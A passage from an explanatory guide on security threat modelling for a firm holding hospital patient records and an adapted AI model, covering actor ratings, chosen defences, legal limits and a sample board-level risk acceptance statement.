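The rating for the state's intent matters most, because it determines whether the state service ranks first or joint last. Searching the logs further won't establish that intent, because the staff would probably miss a skilled intruder. The company should look instead at whose records it holds. In 2018, attackers took the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics in Singapore, and repeatedly searched for the prime minister's. If one of the dozen hospitals treats soldiers or politicians, the company should raise the state's intent rating even if its logs show no sign of an intrusion.

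By contrast, finding out who owns the sixty accounts would not change the order of priorities.

### Choosing the defences and writing the finding

Before settling the scope, the company checks which actors each affordable measure would hinder:

| Measure | Actors it hinders |
|---|---|
| Backups kept offline | Ransomware group, if it locks the systems |
| Two people must approve any bulk copying of records | Engineer; any outsider with one stolen password |
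| Identity checks and usage limits for customers | Resellers; competitor |
| Removing names and addresses before training | Anyone who steals the adapted weights or questions the model |

The engineer is in scope despite a combined level of 2, because the two-person approval that the company needs against outsiders with stolen passwords also protects against the engineer. Removing names from the records reduces the harm from any attacker, so the company should do it even if every rating is wrong. It won't make the records anonymous, because a rare disease and a date of treatment may be enough to identify someone.

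The law limits which remaining risks the company can accept. In the United States, firms that handle hospitals' patient data must protect it against "reasonably anticipated" threats, and after the attack on Change Healthcare, it would be hard to argue that ransomware is not one of them. The company should also tell the hospitals which risks it has decided to accept, since the decision concerns their patients.

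The final document should be short enough for a board to read. It should name the actors on both sides of the line, state the reason for each exclusion and give the date of the next review. For this company, it might read:

> The company will protect its patient records, adapted model and customer service against ransomware groups, copying competitors, resellers and its own engineers. Ransomware groups have the highest priority because they could interrupt care and publish the records. A ransomware group is likely to attempt a break-in within the next twelve months. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because it is based on attacks reported by two similar firms, not on any against the company itself. The company will not try to stop a state service that singles it out, because the necessary defences would make online sales impractical and it knows of no reason why a state would want these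 records. It has seen no sign of such an operation but would probably miss one. A successful operation could expose all 400,000 records. Existing measures should still stop most mass phishing, including by states. The capability ratings assume AI tools available in December 2026, and the security team will review the ratings by 5 March 2027. It will review the exclusion of state services immediately if the company finds records of soldiers or senior officials, or if a government reports state attacks on similar firms. The chief executive accepts the remaining risk on behalf of the company. The board has approved this decision, and the hospitals have received a copy.
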